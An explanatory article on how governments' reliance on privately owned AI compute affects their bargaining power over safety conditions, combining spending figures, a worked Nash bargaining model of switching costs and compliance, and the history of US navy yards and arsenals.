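# Government dependence on private compute and its effect on safety bargaining power

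## What governments rent, what they own, and what they can demand

A government depends on private compute when it relies on companies for the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). Compute covers the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the buildings that house the chips and the software that connects them. Government laboratories once operated the largest machines suited to this work, but companies now own most of the largest ones. Governments rent capacity from those companies or buy access to models that run on it.

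Dependence on private suppliers matters for safety because a government often wants more from a supplier than a working product. It may want its own experts to test a model for dangerous abilities, or prompt notice when someone breaks into the supplier's systems. The supplier can refuse, and some people argue that a government with no alternative must then accept the supplier's terms. Others reply that governments are among the world's largest buyers, and that large buyers can usually set terms.

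Here, "provider" means any company that sells governments computing capacity, cloud services or access to models. Hyperscalers are the few providers that run very large cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Chips, data centres, clouds and models

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes compute as a stack of hardware, software and infrastructure. For a government acquiring AI, that stack comes as four things it can own or rent separately: chips, a data centre, a cloud service and a model. Owning one of them gives the government little control over the next.

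A ministry can buy chips, but Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's own software, CUDA, so the buyer still depends on Nvidia after the sale. A data centre supplies the building, power, cooling and cabling, but its owner may have no say over the computing inside, because there can be several layers of leases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, recorded a plan for one very large cluster at Abilene, Texas, in which Oracle would lease the cluster, Microsoft would lease it from Oracle, and OpenAI would rent it from Microsoft. A security requirement in a contract with any one of these companies binds the others only if that company writes it into its own contracts.

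The cloud service is the software that lets customers use the machines remotely. Its operator decides who can log in, when the software changes and what usage records exist. The model runs on top of this software. It is essentially a file of trained parameters, or weights, which the developer of a leading model usually keeps to itself. A government could own the chips, the building and the cloud software and still need the developer's consent to run the model. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters and run them on a suitable machine.

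American agencies mostly rent near the top of this stack. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that most of the contracts were for services, in which the provider runs the system and continuously delivers its output. GAO thought this was often the better approach because AI, unlike boxed software, needs constant reassessment. Buying a service can also leave the agency with little to keep when the contract ends.

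Public spending on compute does not always buy ownership. Davies and Vipra found governments funding general-purpose supercomputers, machines specifically for AI, networks of smaller sites, and vouchers that researchers or firms spend with commercial clouds. Vouchers widen access but do not reduce dependence on private providers, and they may subsidise the incumbents. Most of the schemes serve researchers, so a government can own a first-rate supercomputer while its ministries run on a rented cloud. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would each hold the equivalent of at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of AI compute, but a public fund would cover only about a third of the capital cost, according to interface, a European think tank.

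### Who owns the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each used AI chips and reached at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading machine of its day. The paper classes their owners as private, public (governments and universities together) or mixed. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent.

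Governments kept building supercomputers throughout, but the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. In June 2023 the most powerful system in the dataset was still Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, cost about $600 million and had 22 per cent of Colossus's performance.

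These shares have wide margins of error. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity that fits their definition, so one additional system can shift the distribution noticeably. The true public share is probably below 15 per cent, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The figures are also global and describe ownership, and a public body that owns no supercomputer may still rent plenty of capacity.

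Epoch AI more recently estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI does not count governments separately, so these figures do not directly update the public share. But any compute that governments own is part of the remaining 29 per cent, which also includes that of xAI, smaller cloud companies and Chinese buyers.

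The best-known model developers also rent most of their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*; OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million, with uncertainty of several hundred thousand either way. El Capitan, at 22 per cent of Colossus, comes to roughly 44,000, so OpenAI's use is about forty times as large. This compares one machine with a whole fleet and leaves out the new machines that the US Energy Department is adding, but adjusting for these would not close the gap. A government could not run a leading developer's entire service on its own hardware. For most agencies, the more relevant comparison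 is running a model for their own staff, which takes far less compute.

### Safety conditions and use restrictions

A safety condition is a requirement that a government puts on a provider in order to reduce harm. The main kinds, with an example of each, are:

- Security standards. A cloud service goes through FedRAMP, the US federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services before agencies rely on them.
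- Testing access. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole federal government, puts leading models through reliability tests before it awards multi-year contracts for USAi, its chat platform for agencies.
- Limits on data. A contract clause that GSA has proposed would forbid providers to train AI on government data, according to Winvale, a contracting consultancy.
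- Documentation and audits. The White House budget office tells agencies to specify, when they invite bids, what documentation they need for AI that affects people's rights or safety.
- Incident reports. A contract might oblige a developer to tell the government within a fixed number of hours that someone has stolen a model's weights, much as some American states now require incident reports by law.

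Contract clauses can combine safety conditions with other aims, so a provider that objects to a clause may not object to its safety conditions. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to GSA's draft. The objections concerned, among other things, its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

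Providers also set conditions for their government customers by restricting how their tools are used. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives the best-known example, Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its tools for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Such a restriction may be just as protective in aim as a government's safety condition, but here the provider is making the demand, so the government's dependence may strengthen that demand instead of weakening it.

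A contract may lack a safety condition because the agency was in a hurry, not because the provider had the upper hand. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool to help towns plan for natural disasters, and used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one so that it could meet its deadlines. Officials told GAO that they therefore could not require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the award. Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, began without well-defined requirements because the Defense Department wanted the capability quickly, and managers found that they could not hold vendors to their deliverables. GAO does not describe a vendor refusing anything in either case, only agencies that had not set requirements or had chosen a contract that did not let them add any.

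### Customer, owner, lawmaker

A government can deal with a provider as a customer, as the owner of an alternative, or as a lawmaker.

As a customer, a government can negotiate a condition into a contract without waiting for a legislature, but the provider has to agree. The condition normally applies only to the product being sold and lasts only as long as the contract.

If talks with a private provider fail, a government with its own machines and a usable model can move some of the work in-house, which makes its threat to leave believable. It also employs people who know what the work costs and which tests are practical. Its system must be able to do the jobs that cannot stop, but it need not match the best private system.

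A statute can bind every company in the jurisdiction without its consent, including those that sell the government nothing. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest machines and the total extent of their infrastructure. Laws take time and votes to pass, and they are much harder to enforce against a company abroad. A country that rents compute from foreign providers therefore has less legal power over them than the United States has over companies on its own soil.

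In practice the positions affect one another. A provider may accept a contract clause because it expects a harsher statute if it refuses, and legislators may hesitate to penalise the company that keeps the tax office running. The second possibility is the most serious form of dependence, because the government's weakness as a customer would also weaken it as a lawmaker, a role that in principle has nothing to do with purchasing.

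### Two claims about renting

The argument that renting weakens governments starts from the outside option, meaning what a party gets if the deal fails. A ministry that has moved its records and trained its staff on one provider's system faces switching costs, which are the money, time and lost function of moving elsewhere. If those costs are high enough, nobody believes the ministry would leave, and it is locked in. Renting may also leave governments knowing less about AI. Companies publish less about their research than public laboratories do, and Pilz and colleagues warn that governments may struggle to track what new models can do, or even how much AI infrastructure is on their own territory. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed on this point reported too little access to technical experts. A government without that expertise might win a testing clause but be unable to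 tell whether the test meant anything.

A good argument for renting is that hardware ages quickly. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, so a $600 million machine soon becomes slow by comparison, and a government that rents can switch to whichever provider is ahead. A GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista and Ask Jeeves, two search engines that Google overtook. Deltek's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026) notes that cloud software licences tend to be short, which often lets agencies shift their spending to newer or cheaper products. Buyers also sometimes refuse a vendor's price, as the Army did when it turned down proposals that priced AI licences for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million annually across the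 fleet.

The argument for large purchases is that if a government pools its demand, a provider may accept a condition to keep the account. The provider may then apply that condition to every customer, because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two, and the contract condition would work somewhat like a regulation.

Both claims can be right about different governments, or about different layers of the technology that one government uses. An agency might be able to switch chat assistants in a month but need years to leave its cloud provider. Which claim applies depends on three questions: whether the government can credibly threaten to leave, whether its business is worth more to the provider than compliance would cost, and whether it can verify compliance. Published figures allow a rough answer to the second question for the United States.

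### How large a customer the US government is

Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) counted $808 billion in unclassified federal contract obligations, meaning money that agencies had legally committed, in fiscal 2025. The Defense Department accounted for $521 billion of that total.

AI is a very small part of that. Denford and colleagues searched federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found $7.2 billion obligated, or about $2.8 billion a year over the 31 months. The same contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, the amount agencies could spend if they used every option and order. The Defense Department held 98.9 per cent of that potential value, and all the civilian agencies together held about $1 billion, so nearly all of whatever buying power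 exists belongs to one department.

A keyword search will miss a lot of AI spending. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) put AI obligations for those three years at $5.6 billion, or about $1.9 billion a year, while Denford and colleagues' method had found only $675 million up to September 2023. The newer figure could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

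Anthropic has disclosed its revenue because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By the end of October its run-rate, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's own dealings with the Pentagon had broken down by then, so these figures are included here only to show the size of a leading developer. The Defense Department's July 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies were capped at $200 million each.

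TBR's *U.S. Federal Cloud Ecosystem Report* (2025) estimated the federal cloud market at about $17 billion in fiscal 2024 and $20 billion to $21 billion in fiscal 2025. By comparison, Pilz and colleagues cite 2025 investment plans of $80 billion at Microsoft, for AI infrastructure alone, and more than $100 billion at Amazon's cloud division. This comparison is only rough, because capital spending is not revenue.

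| Comparison | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One $200 million Defense Department ceiling, all spent in a year, against Anthropic's run-rate | $0.2bn ÷ $81bn | 0.25% |
| All recorded federal AI obligations for a year, as if one such developer received everything | $2.8bn ÷ $81bn | 3.5% |
| The unspent $84.6 billion of potential value, spread over five years, on the same assumption | $16.9bn ÷ $81bn | 21% |
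| The federal cloud market in fiscal 2025 against Amazon's and Microsoft's investment plans | $20.5bn ÷ $180bn | 11% |

The first two results suggest that revenue alone gives governments little leverage over developers. At Anthropic's October rate, $200 million is about 22 hours of sales. The 3.5 per cent figure is far too high, because the money went to many vendors, and the large ones that Denford and colleagues name from their earlier count, Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services, are contractors and software firms, not developers of leading models. Only in the third row would losing the government's business badly hurt a developer, and that result depends on agencies spending every dollar they might, all with one developer.

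Cloud companies have more at stake, but the 11 per cent figure overstates how much, because much of the federal cloud budget never reaches a hyperscaler. Deltek found that engineering work accounted for $4.6 billion, a quarter of the identifiable federal cloud market, in fiscal 2023, and small businesses earned $4.4 billion from federal cloud contracts in fiscal 2025. Market growth strengthens the government's bargaining position, and both TBR and Deltek expect the market to pass $30 billion by fiscal 2028.

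*Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) relays a McKinsey forecast that agencies will move from $1 introductory contracts for AI models to commercial prices through 2027. GSA's September 2026 agreement with OpenAI gives agencies a 50 per cent discount with no minimum spending (McGreevy and Mizell, 2026, *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees with artificial intelligence*). A company that charges a dollar presumably wants something other than this year's revenue, perhaps later sales or the standing that comes with a government client. Those motives give the government some leverage that is not shown in the table. But the low price also gives agencies a reason to start relying on a product before they know what it would cost to switch.

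Published figures miss some government spending. Bloomberg Government's total excludes classified contracts, and the Defense Department's list of more than 200 AI activities is itself classified. Unclassified records are incomplete too. Civilian agencies stopped reporting their cloud spending several years ago, according to Data Center Dynamics, and AI included in other products, like the chatbot a vendor added to GSA's building-maintenance software, may never appear in a contract description. The missing spending could therefore be large. But the government would have to pay a developer $8.1 billion a year to provide a tenth of its revenue, if that developer earned at Anthropic's October rate. That is nearly three times what Denford and colleagues' count implies for all AI vendors combined.

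## What gives a buyer bargaining power: a worked model

A customer's bargaining power depends on what each side would lose if they failed to agree, so the customer's share of the company's revenue is only a rough guide to it. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the standard way of working this out. He imagined two people who can both gain by co-operating, and assumed that they are rational, equally good at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences. He set three conditions for a reasonable settlement. No other deal should leave both people better off. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. And removing options they would not have chosen should not change the deal.

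Nash proved that only one settlement meets these conditions. It is the deal that makes the product of the two people's gains as large as possible, counting each gain from what that person would have with no deal. When the two can also pay each other money, they should choose the deal with the largest total gain and divide that gain equally. For an agency buying from a provider, the rule is:

agency's payoff = A + ½ × (T − A − P)

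T is the total value of the deal to both sides, and A and P are the values of the agency's and the provider's outside options. If the agency's outside option improves by 10, the agency ends up 5 better off, even though it still takes the deal.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, reached the same result with a model in which bargainers take turns making offers. The bargainers want to settle because they are impatient or because the talks might collapse. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

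### An agency, its provider and a rival

Suppose an agency pays 60 for a cloud service it values at 100, which leaves it 40 better off. (All figures are in millions of dollars over the life of one contract.) The agency wants a safety condition, say the right to test the system for security weaknesses, and values it at 15. Its provider refuses. A rival offers a slightly worse service, worth 95 to the agency, at the same price, but accepts the condition. Before the cost of moving, the rival's offer would leave the agency 95 + 15 − 60 = 50 better off, compared with 40 now.

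If moving costs 5, the agency ends up with 45, which is more than the 40 it has now, so the provider should believe a threat to leave. If the rival's offer is the same but moving costs 30, the agency ends up with only 20, and the provider can ignore the threat.

The provider earns 20 on the account, after costs of 40, so it would accept a condition that cost it 8 and keep 12 rather than lose the customer. But if the condition cost 200, because it meant redesigning a system that all the provider's customers share, the provider would rather lose the 20, however believable the agency's threat is. If ten such agencies acted together, the provider would lose 200 either way, so it would take an eleventh to make accepting the better choice. If a law required the provider to comply in order to sell to anyone in the country, and those sales earned it 2,000, it would pay the 200.

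The provider compares its profit on the account with the cost of complying, regardless of its total revenue. A government that supplies less than one per cent of a developer's revenue can therefore still win a condition that costs little to meet. The small size of federal AI spending matters most for conditions that would require a developer to change the model it sells to everyone.

### How switching costs grow

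An agency's switching cost may rise from 5 to 30 over a few years. Williamson (2009) explains how in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*. Many firms may bid for a contract at first, but the winner and the customer then invest in things that are worth much less outside their relationship. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, neither has many real alternatives. Some of these investments are obvious from the start, like a purpose-built plant. Others accumulate as people learn on the job, and an agency may not notice them until it tries to leave.

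Either side can then demand better terms because the other is already committed. Economists call this hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. A publisher agrees to rent the press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's $4,000 of fixed costs and $1,500 of running costs. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer on the site would pay only $3,500. The publisher can now claim that business is bad and push the rent down almost to $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept. The owner can also hold up the publisher if no other press is available quickly, by inventing breakdowns or high maintenance costs and asking for more than $5,500.

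A good contract does not fully solve this. Klein and colleagues point out that the owner's threat to remove the press is believable even if it is illegal, because the publisher would suffer heavy losses long before a court ruled. They suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers, who can more easily wait for another printer, generally do not. By the same reasoning, an agency has less to fear from renting machines for a research project than from renting the system that pays pensions.

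A contract that protects one side can also expose the other. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, so that Fisher could safely invest in specialised metal-stamping machines. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply, and General Motors came to think the price far too high, but it had promised not to buy elsewhere. Fisher also refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Klein and colleagues give this account, but other economists, including Ronald Coase, later disputed that Fisher had taken advantage of General Motors' dependence.

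Governments can hold up companies too. Klein and colleagues mention investors in politically unstable countries, who have reason to fear the rules will change once they have invested. A provider that has built a data centre for a single government customer has a similar worry.

A customer has some control over how dependent it becomes. Williamson notes that buyers and sellers can redesign a product to make it less specific to their relationship, though it usually performs less well as a result. An agency might keep its records in a format that rival clouds can read, or avoid a convenient feature that only one provider offers. In the example, cutting the switching cost from 30 to 5 would let the agency win a condition worth 15 without a higher price, so it should be willing to give up anything worth less than 15 to make that cut.

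### When bargaining power changes only the price

An agency with a switching cost of 30 fails to get its safety condition only because the price is held at 60. The condition is worth 15 to the agency and costs the provider 8, so adopting it makes the two of them 7 better off in total. That gives them a reason to agree on a price that lets both gain.

The first case is the locked-in agency. If the talks fail, the old contract continues, giving the agency 40 and the provider 20. Nash's rule divides the extra 7 from a new deal equally, so each side gains 3.5. The price rises by 11.5 to 71.5.

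The agency with a switching cost of 5 gets the same condition more cheaply. If talks fail, it leaves and has 45, while the provider has nothing. If they agree, the service and the condition are worth 115 to the agency and cost the provider 48, which leaves 67 between them. That is 22 more than they would have apart, and they split this gain equally. At a price of 59, the agency ends up with 56 and the provider with 11.

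That figure assumes that failed talks end the relationship. If the two can continue under the old contract while they negotiate, the agency's option to leave only means that the provider must offer the agency at least 45. The price then settles at 70, and the condition still goes into the contract.

| | Moving costs 5 | Moving costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's gain if it leaves | 45 | 20 |
| Price can change | Condition adopted, at a price of 59 to 70 | Condition adopted, at a price of 71.5 |
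| Price fixed at 60 | Condition adopted; agency has 55, provider 12 | Condition refused; agency has 40, provider 20 |

In *How Bargaining Power Affects Non-Price Terms in Contracts*, Choi and Triantis (2024) describe the conventional view in law and economics that bargaining power should affect a contract's price but not its other terms. People who negotiate contracts for a living often disagree, and explain terms such as warranties and termination rights by which side had more power. The conventional view is close to an argument Coase made in 1960. He showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient result whichever of them held the legal rights at the start. Williamson stresses that Coase did not think bargaining was ever free, and wanted economists to study what happens when it is not.

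So a government with little leverage can often still get a safety condition by paying for it. A refusal doesn't prove that the government is weak, since the condition may cost more than it is worth. But in several situations common in government, leverage determines whether a condition is adopted, not just who pays for it.

One is a fixed price, since an agency may be buying from a price list or may have no budget left. The provider then has to bear the whole cost of 8, and will do so only if it fears losing the account. The locked-in agency goes without a condition that would have been worth 7 to the two sides together, as the last row of the table shows.

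Secrecy about costs can have a similar effect. Choi and Triantis study contracts in which each side keeps its own costs and values private. Suppose the agency believes the condition costs the provider 8 and makes a final offer of 9 extra. If the true cost is 12, the provider will refuse. Both would have gained at a price of 13, but the agency used its power to dictate terms and so lost the condition.

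The benefit may also go to people outside the agency. Suppose the agency gains only 5 of the 15, and the public gains the other 10 because criminals are less likely to steal a model and misuse it. The agency will not pay 8 for something it values at 5, so it will want the condition only if the provider bears at least 3 of the cost. An agency strong enough to insist on that might prefer to insist on a lower price. A legislature, or a purchasing office told to consider the whole public, would count all 15.

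The last situation is hidden compliance, where the agency cannot easily tell whether the provider is doing what it promised. This is a particular problem with cloud services such as Microsoft's government cloud, because much of what keeps them secure happens inside the provider's systems.

### What a contract cannot specify

If the provider agrees to the condition at a price of 60, it earns 12 by complying and 20 by only pretending to. If the agency leaves whenever it catches the provider cheating, cheating is more profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below 40 per cent. A higher price helps because the provider has more to lose. At 70, it earns 22 by complying and 30 by cheating, so a 27 per cent chance of detection is enough to keep it honest. Klein and colleagues describe this kind of premium as an insurance payment against cheating. They think businesses rely on it, and on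 the fear of losing future orders, much more than on the courts.

Paying a premium does not make the provider comply when the customer is locked in. If the locked-in agency discovers that the provider never met the condition, it still gains 28.5 by staying, because it pays 71.5 for a service that is worth 100 even without the condition. Moving to the rival would gain it only 20, so it stays, and the provider knows that it will. Compliance therefore requires an outside penalty. If the chance of detection is one in four, a fine must be more than 32 to outweigh the 8 that the provider saves by not complying.

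A provider may have wide discretion even when it reads the contract honestly. Williamson holds that all complex contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything that might matter. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses this idea to model when a government should run a service itself. In the model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into raising quality. The contract is too vague to forbid the cost-cutting or require the quality improvements.

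A private contractor keeps everything he saves and bears none of the harm to quality. If e is the effort he puts into cutting costs, c the saving and b the harm, society would want him to stop where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, when the net benefit of another unit of effort just equals its cost. He continues until c′(e) = 1 because he ignores the harm. He also does too little to raise quality, because he must persuade the government to pay for each improvement and gets only half the gain. A public manager needs permission for any change and someone else could replace him, so he has little reason to cut costs or improve anything.

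Hart and colleagues conclude that private contractors will always be cheaper but may provide better or worse quality. They find a strong case for public provision where cost-cutting does a lot of damage that the contract cannot prevent and innovation matters little, and they include prisons in this group. They favour private firms for weapons, because innovation is very important and the government can write clear performance requirements. Rented AI shares features with both. Innovation matters enormously and buyers can measure speed and accuracy, but it is much harder to specify how carefully a provider should look for intruders or how hard it should try to find a model's dangerous abilities.

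Contracting out also makes it expensive for a government to change its mind. Hart and colleagues imagine a government that has contracted out its foreign policy and must pay the contractor more each time it wants a new one. Safety conditions for AI are likely to need frequent changes, since researchers keep finding new risks and new ways to test for them. An agency that rents has to negotiate each change unless the contract already allows for it, whereas one that runs its own system can order the change itself. Hart and colleagues observe that the right to use a facility may matter more than legal ownership, so a government that owns a data centre but lets a company operate it has given up most of the control they have in mind.

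Evidence from other public services supports part of this theory. *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) studied ambulances in Stockholm County, where chance largely decides whether a patient gets a public or a private one. The private ambulances cost less and did better on measures in their contracts, such as response time. But their patients had a 1.4 per cent higher risk of dying within three years, or about 420 more deaths a year. The study suggests that the firms had saved money on staff quality.

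Swedish elderly care had the opposite result. Mortality fell after local authorities opened the service to private firms, according to a 2016 study by Bergman and colleagues quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist. The study covered privatisation together with the competition that came with it, and competition may explain the difference, since nobody chooses an ambulance company in an emergency. If that is right, contractors are most likely to neglect hidden quality when their customers have no alternative.

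### Three tests

The example shows how to answer the three questions that decide whether renting weakens a government:

1. The government can credibly leave if its best alternative, after the cost of moving, is better than what it has now. A gain of 45 beats the present 40, and a gain of 20 does not.
2. Its business is worth enough if the provider's profit on the account is more than the cost of complying. A profit of 20 covers a condition costing 8, but not one costing 200.
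3. It can verify compliance well enough if the provider expects to lose more by cheating than it saves. At a price of 60, that takes a better than 40 per cent chance of detection.

Klein and colleagues list similar factors. They expect cheating to be more tempting when it takes longer and costs more to detect a violation, enforce the contract or change suppliers.

A government that cannot leave its provider may still be able to pay for the condition. If its business is too small to give it leverage, it can join with other buyers or pass a law. A government that cannot verify compliance has no comparable remedy. It would be paying for a promise it cannot check, and a law is hard to enforce when nobody can detect violations. The government needs some way to inspect the system, unless it runs the system itself.

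The same questions apply when a provider wants to restrict how a government uses its product. The provider must be able to do without the government's money, the government must value the product more than the freedom it would give up, and the provider must be able to tell how the government is using the product, which may be difficult if the work is secret.

### Officials, careers and laws

The example treats an agency as having one set of preferences. But the office that uses the cloud bears the disruption of moving, while the security staff may be the ones who want the condition. If the office values the condition at only 3, moving would leave it with 95 + 3 − 60 − 5 = 33, less than the 40 it has now, so it will resist a move that would benefit the agency as a whole. A provider that talks to the office every day will probably know this and will not take headquarters' threats to move very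 seriously. The tests still work, but only with the costs and benefits of whoever makes the decision.

Officials also have careers to protect. If a service fails during a move, people will blame the official who ordered the move, whereas a weak safety clause may do no visible harm until that official has left. Hart and colleagues warn that lazy or unmotivated politicians may write bad contracts and then fail to enforce them. Their example is ESMOR, a company that ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service. Its contract specified what kind of guards to hire, but so loosely that ESMOR could employ people who had guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR broke the contract's training requirements outright, told guards not to share information with immigration officials on the site, and encouraged the service to reassign an official who had complained. A riot broke out a few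 months later, in June 1995, and the guards ran away.

The immigration service had staff in the building and faced a clear breach of contract, but did not do all it could to enforce the terms. The ability to verify compliance therefore helps little unless somebody has a reason to act on the findings. Public ownership does not guarantee such a reason either. Hart and colleagues expect corrupt politicians to contract out too much, because a private owner can afford larger bribes than a public manager who might lose his job. But they also expect politicians who depend on public-sector unions to keep too much in-house.

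A more serious objection is that the law that put 2,000 at stake works only if the provider expects the government to enforce it. If the only penalty is exclusion from the market, every agency with a switching cost of 30 would fall from 40 to 20 when the provider left. Fifty such agencies would lose 1,000 between them, and the provider might reasonably doubt that legislators would let that happen. Legislators might not even pass the law.

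Legislators can reduce this problem by choosing a different penalty. A fine of 300 that was sure to be imposed would make the provider spend 200 on compliance, and no agency would have to move. The provider could still threaten to withdraw from the country, but it would lose 2,000 by leaving. The threat is more believable from a foreign company that earns little there. If its profits in the country were only 150, it would rather leave than spend 200, and a government that depended on it would have good reason to hesitate.

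## Government shipyards, aircraft plants and war factories in the United States

From the Revolutionary War until the middle of the twentieth century, the US government made many of its own weapons. Its factories gave officials an alternative to private suppliers and a way to find out what the work should cost. This history gives mixed support to the idea that a government bargains better when it owns some production capacity, partly because officials often failed to use these advantages.

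### Armouries, navy yards and the Naval Aircraft Factory

The Army had about half a dozen old arsenals before the Second World War, according to *Forging the Sword*, a history of government-owned defence plants (Shiman and Webster, 1997). Springfield in Massachusetts, which dated from 1777, designed and made rifles, and Watervliet in New York made artillery. The arsenals produced little in peacetime, but their staff worked out how to manufacture each weapon and wrote instructions so that in a war they could teach companies that had never made it.

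The Navy had eight shipyards, some almost as old as the country, and a gun factory in Washington that was its only source of 16-inch guns for battleships. In 1917 it founded the Naval Aircraft Factory in Philadelphia. According to *Problems of the Naval Aircraft Factory During the War*, the Navy wanted to secure part of its aircraft supply, to have its own factory for experimental work, and to get cost data to help it deal with private manufacturers. Making part of what one buys, to learn the true cost and keep an alternative to private suppliers, is called yardstick production.

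Military orders fell sharply in the 1920s and there was almost no civilian demand for aircraft. Struggling manufacturers campaigned against the factory as "government competition" (Trimble, 1986). Officials kept it open, but adopted policies that gave it a defined place in naval purchasing and eased the companies' difficulties. Suppliers have a reason to want a public plant closed when its prices make theirs look high.

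The Navy used its option to manufacture for itself most fully with gunpowder. In the late 1890s it depended entirely on commercial powder makers, so it built its own plant at Indian Head, Maryland. Shortly before the First World War, after price-fixing scandals among the commercial manufacturers, it made Indian Head its only peacetime supplier. After the war it still placed small orders with duPont to keep the company's plant in working condition as a private alternative to its own factory.

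### How a public yard can check a private price

In yardstick production, a public yard builds a ship of the type that private yards are bidding for, or estimates what one would cost. Its accountants add up the labour, materials and overhead, and officials compare the total with the private bids and ask about any large gap. If no bidder will lower its price, they have the public yard build the ship. In the worked model of bargaining, an agency that misjudged its provider's costs lost a deal that would have suited both sides. A public yard makes that mistake less likely and improves the agency's outside option.

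The *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), by the Senate Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry, cites preliminary studies that found cruisers cost about $2.1 million less in navy yards than in private yards in 1927, and $1.8 million less in 1929. In 1933 the lowest navy-yard estimate was $1.1 million below the lowest private fixed-price bid and $5.4 million below the highest.

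The profits that the companies reported on six cruisers, between 21.8 and 36.9 per cent, help to explain the difference. New York Shipbuilding made $2.9 million on one of them, the *Chester*, which is more than the whole navy-yard saving in 1927. A navy yard could therefore have been less efficient than New York Shipbuilding and still have been cheaper.

These comparisons probably make the navy yards look somewhat better than they were. The yards paid no taxes and did not have to earn a return for shareholders. The 1933 figures also compare an estimate with firm bids, and the government would have paid for any overrun at a navy yard.

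The Navy made little use of them. It usually wanted work to begin as soon as possible, and its yards did not learn what speed and fuel consumption the private builders were guaranteeing until after the bids were opened. The Navy also had no staff to examine the builders' costs. Naval officials had been telling congressional committees that New York Shipbuilding made $983,000 on the *Chester*, about a third of the profit the company reported to the Senate.

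Comparing the private bids with one another did not help much either. In 1929 the Navy asked for bids on two cruisers, and the three largest private builders each bid on only one. In 1933 two shipbuilders wrote down lists of the low bidders weeks before the bids were opened. The Senate committee remarked that if the companies had no conversations about bidding, "there was telepathy", but it did not establish that they had colluded.

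The navy yards also depended on private companies for ship plans. By the mid-1930s these companies drew most or all of the plans for the Navy's new light cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers, including ships that navy yards were to build. The Navy received $238 million of public works money in 1933, and the companies' slow work on the plans caused much of the delay that followed.

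The Navy had given up its advantage in submarines. One officer said it had handed 15 years of its own development work to the Electric Boat Company to keep at least one commercial builder in the business. Another shipbuilder that wanted to compete could not find out how much Electric Boat's patents would cost.

### The Vinson-Trammell Act

By 1933 the Navy was dividing its orders between public and private yards. That August it awarded 21 ships to seven private yards, for about $130 million, and assigned 16 to navy yards, according to Marine Review's *Naval Shipbuilding Program Contracts Awarded* (1933). The Vinson-Trammell Act (U.S. Congress, 1934) made this practice a rule and authorised enough new ships to bring the Navy up to the limits in two arms treaties.

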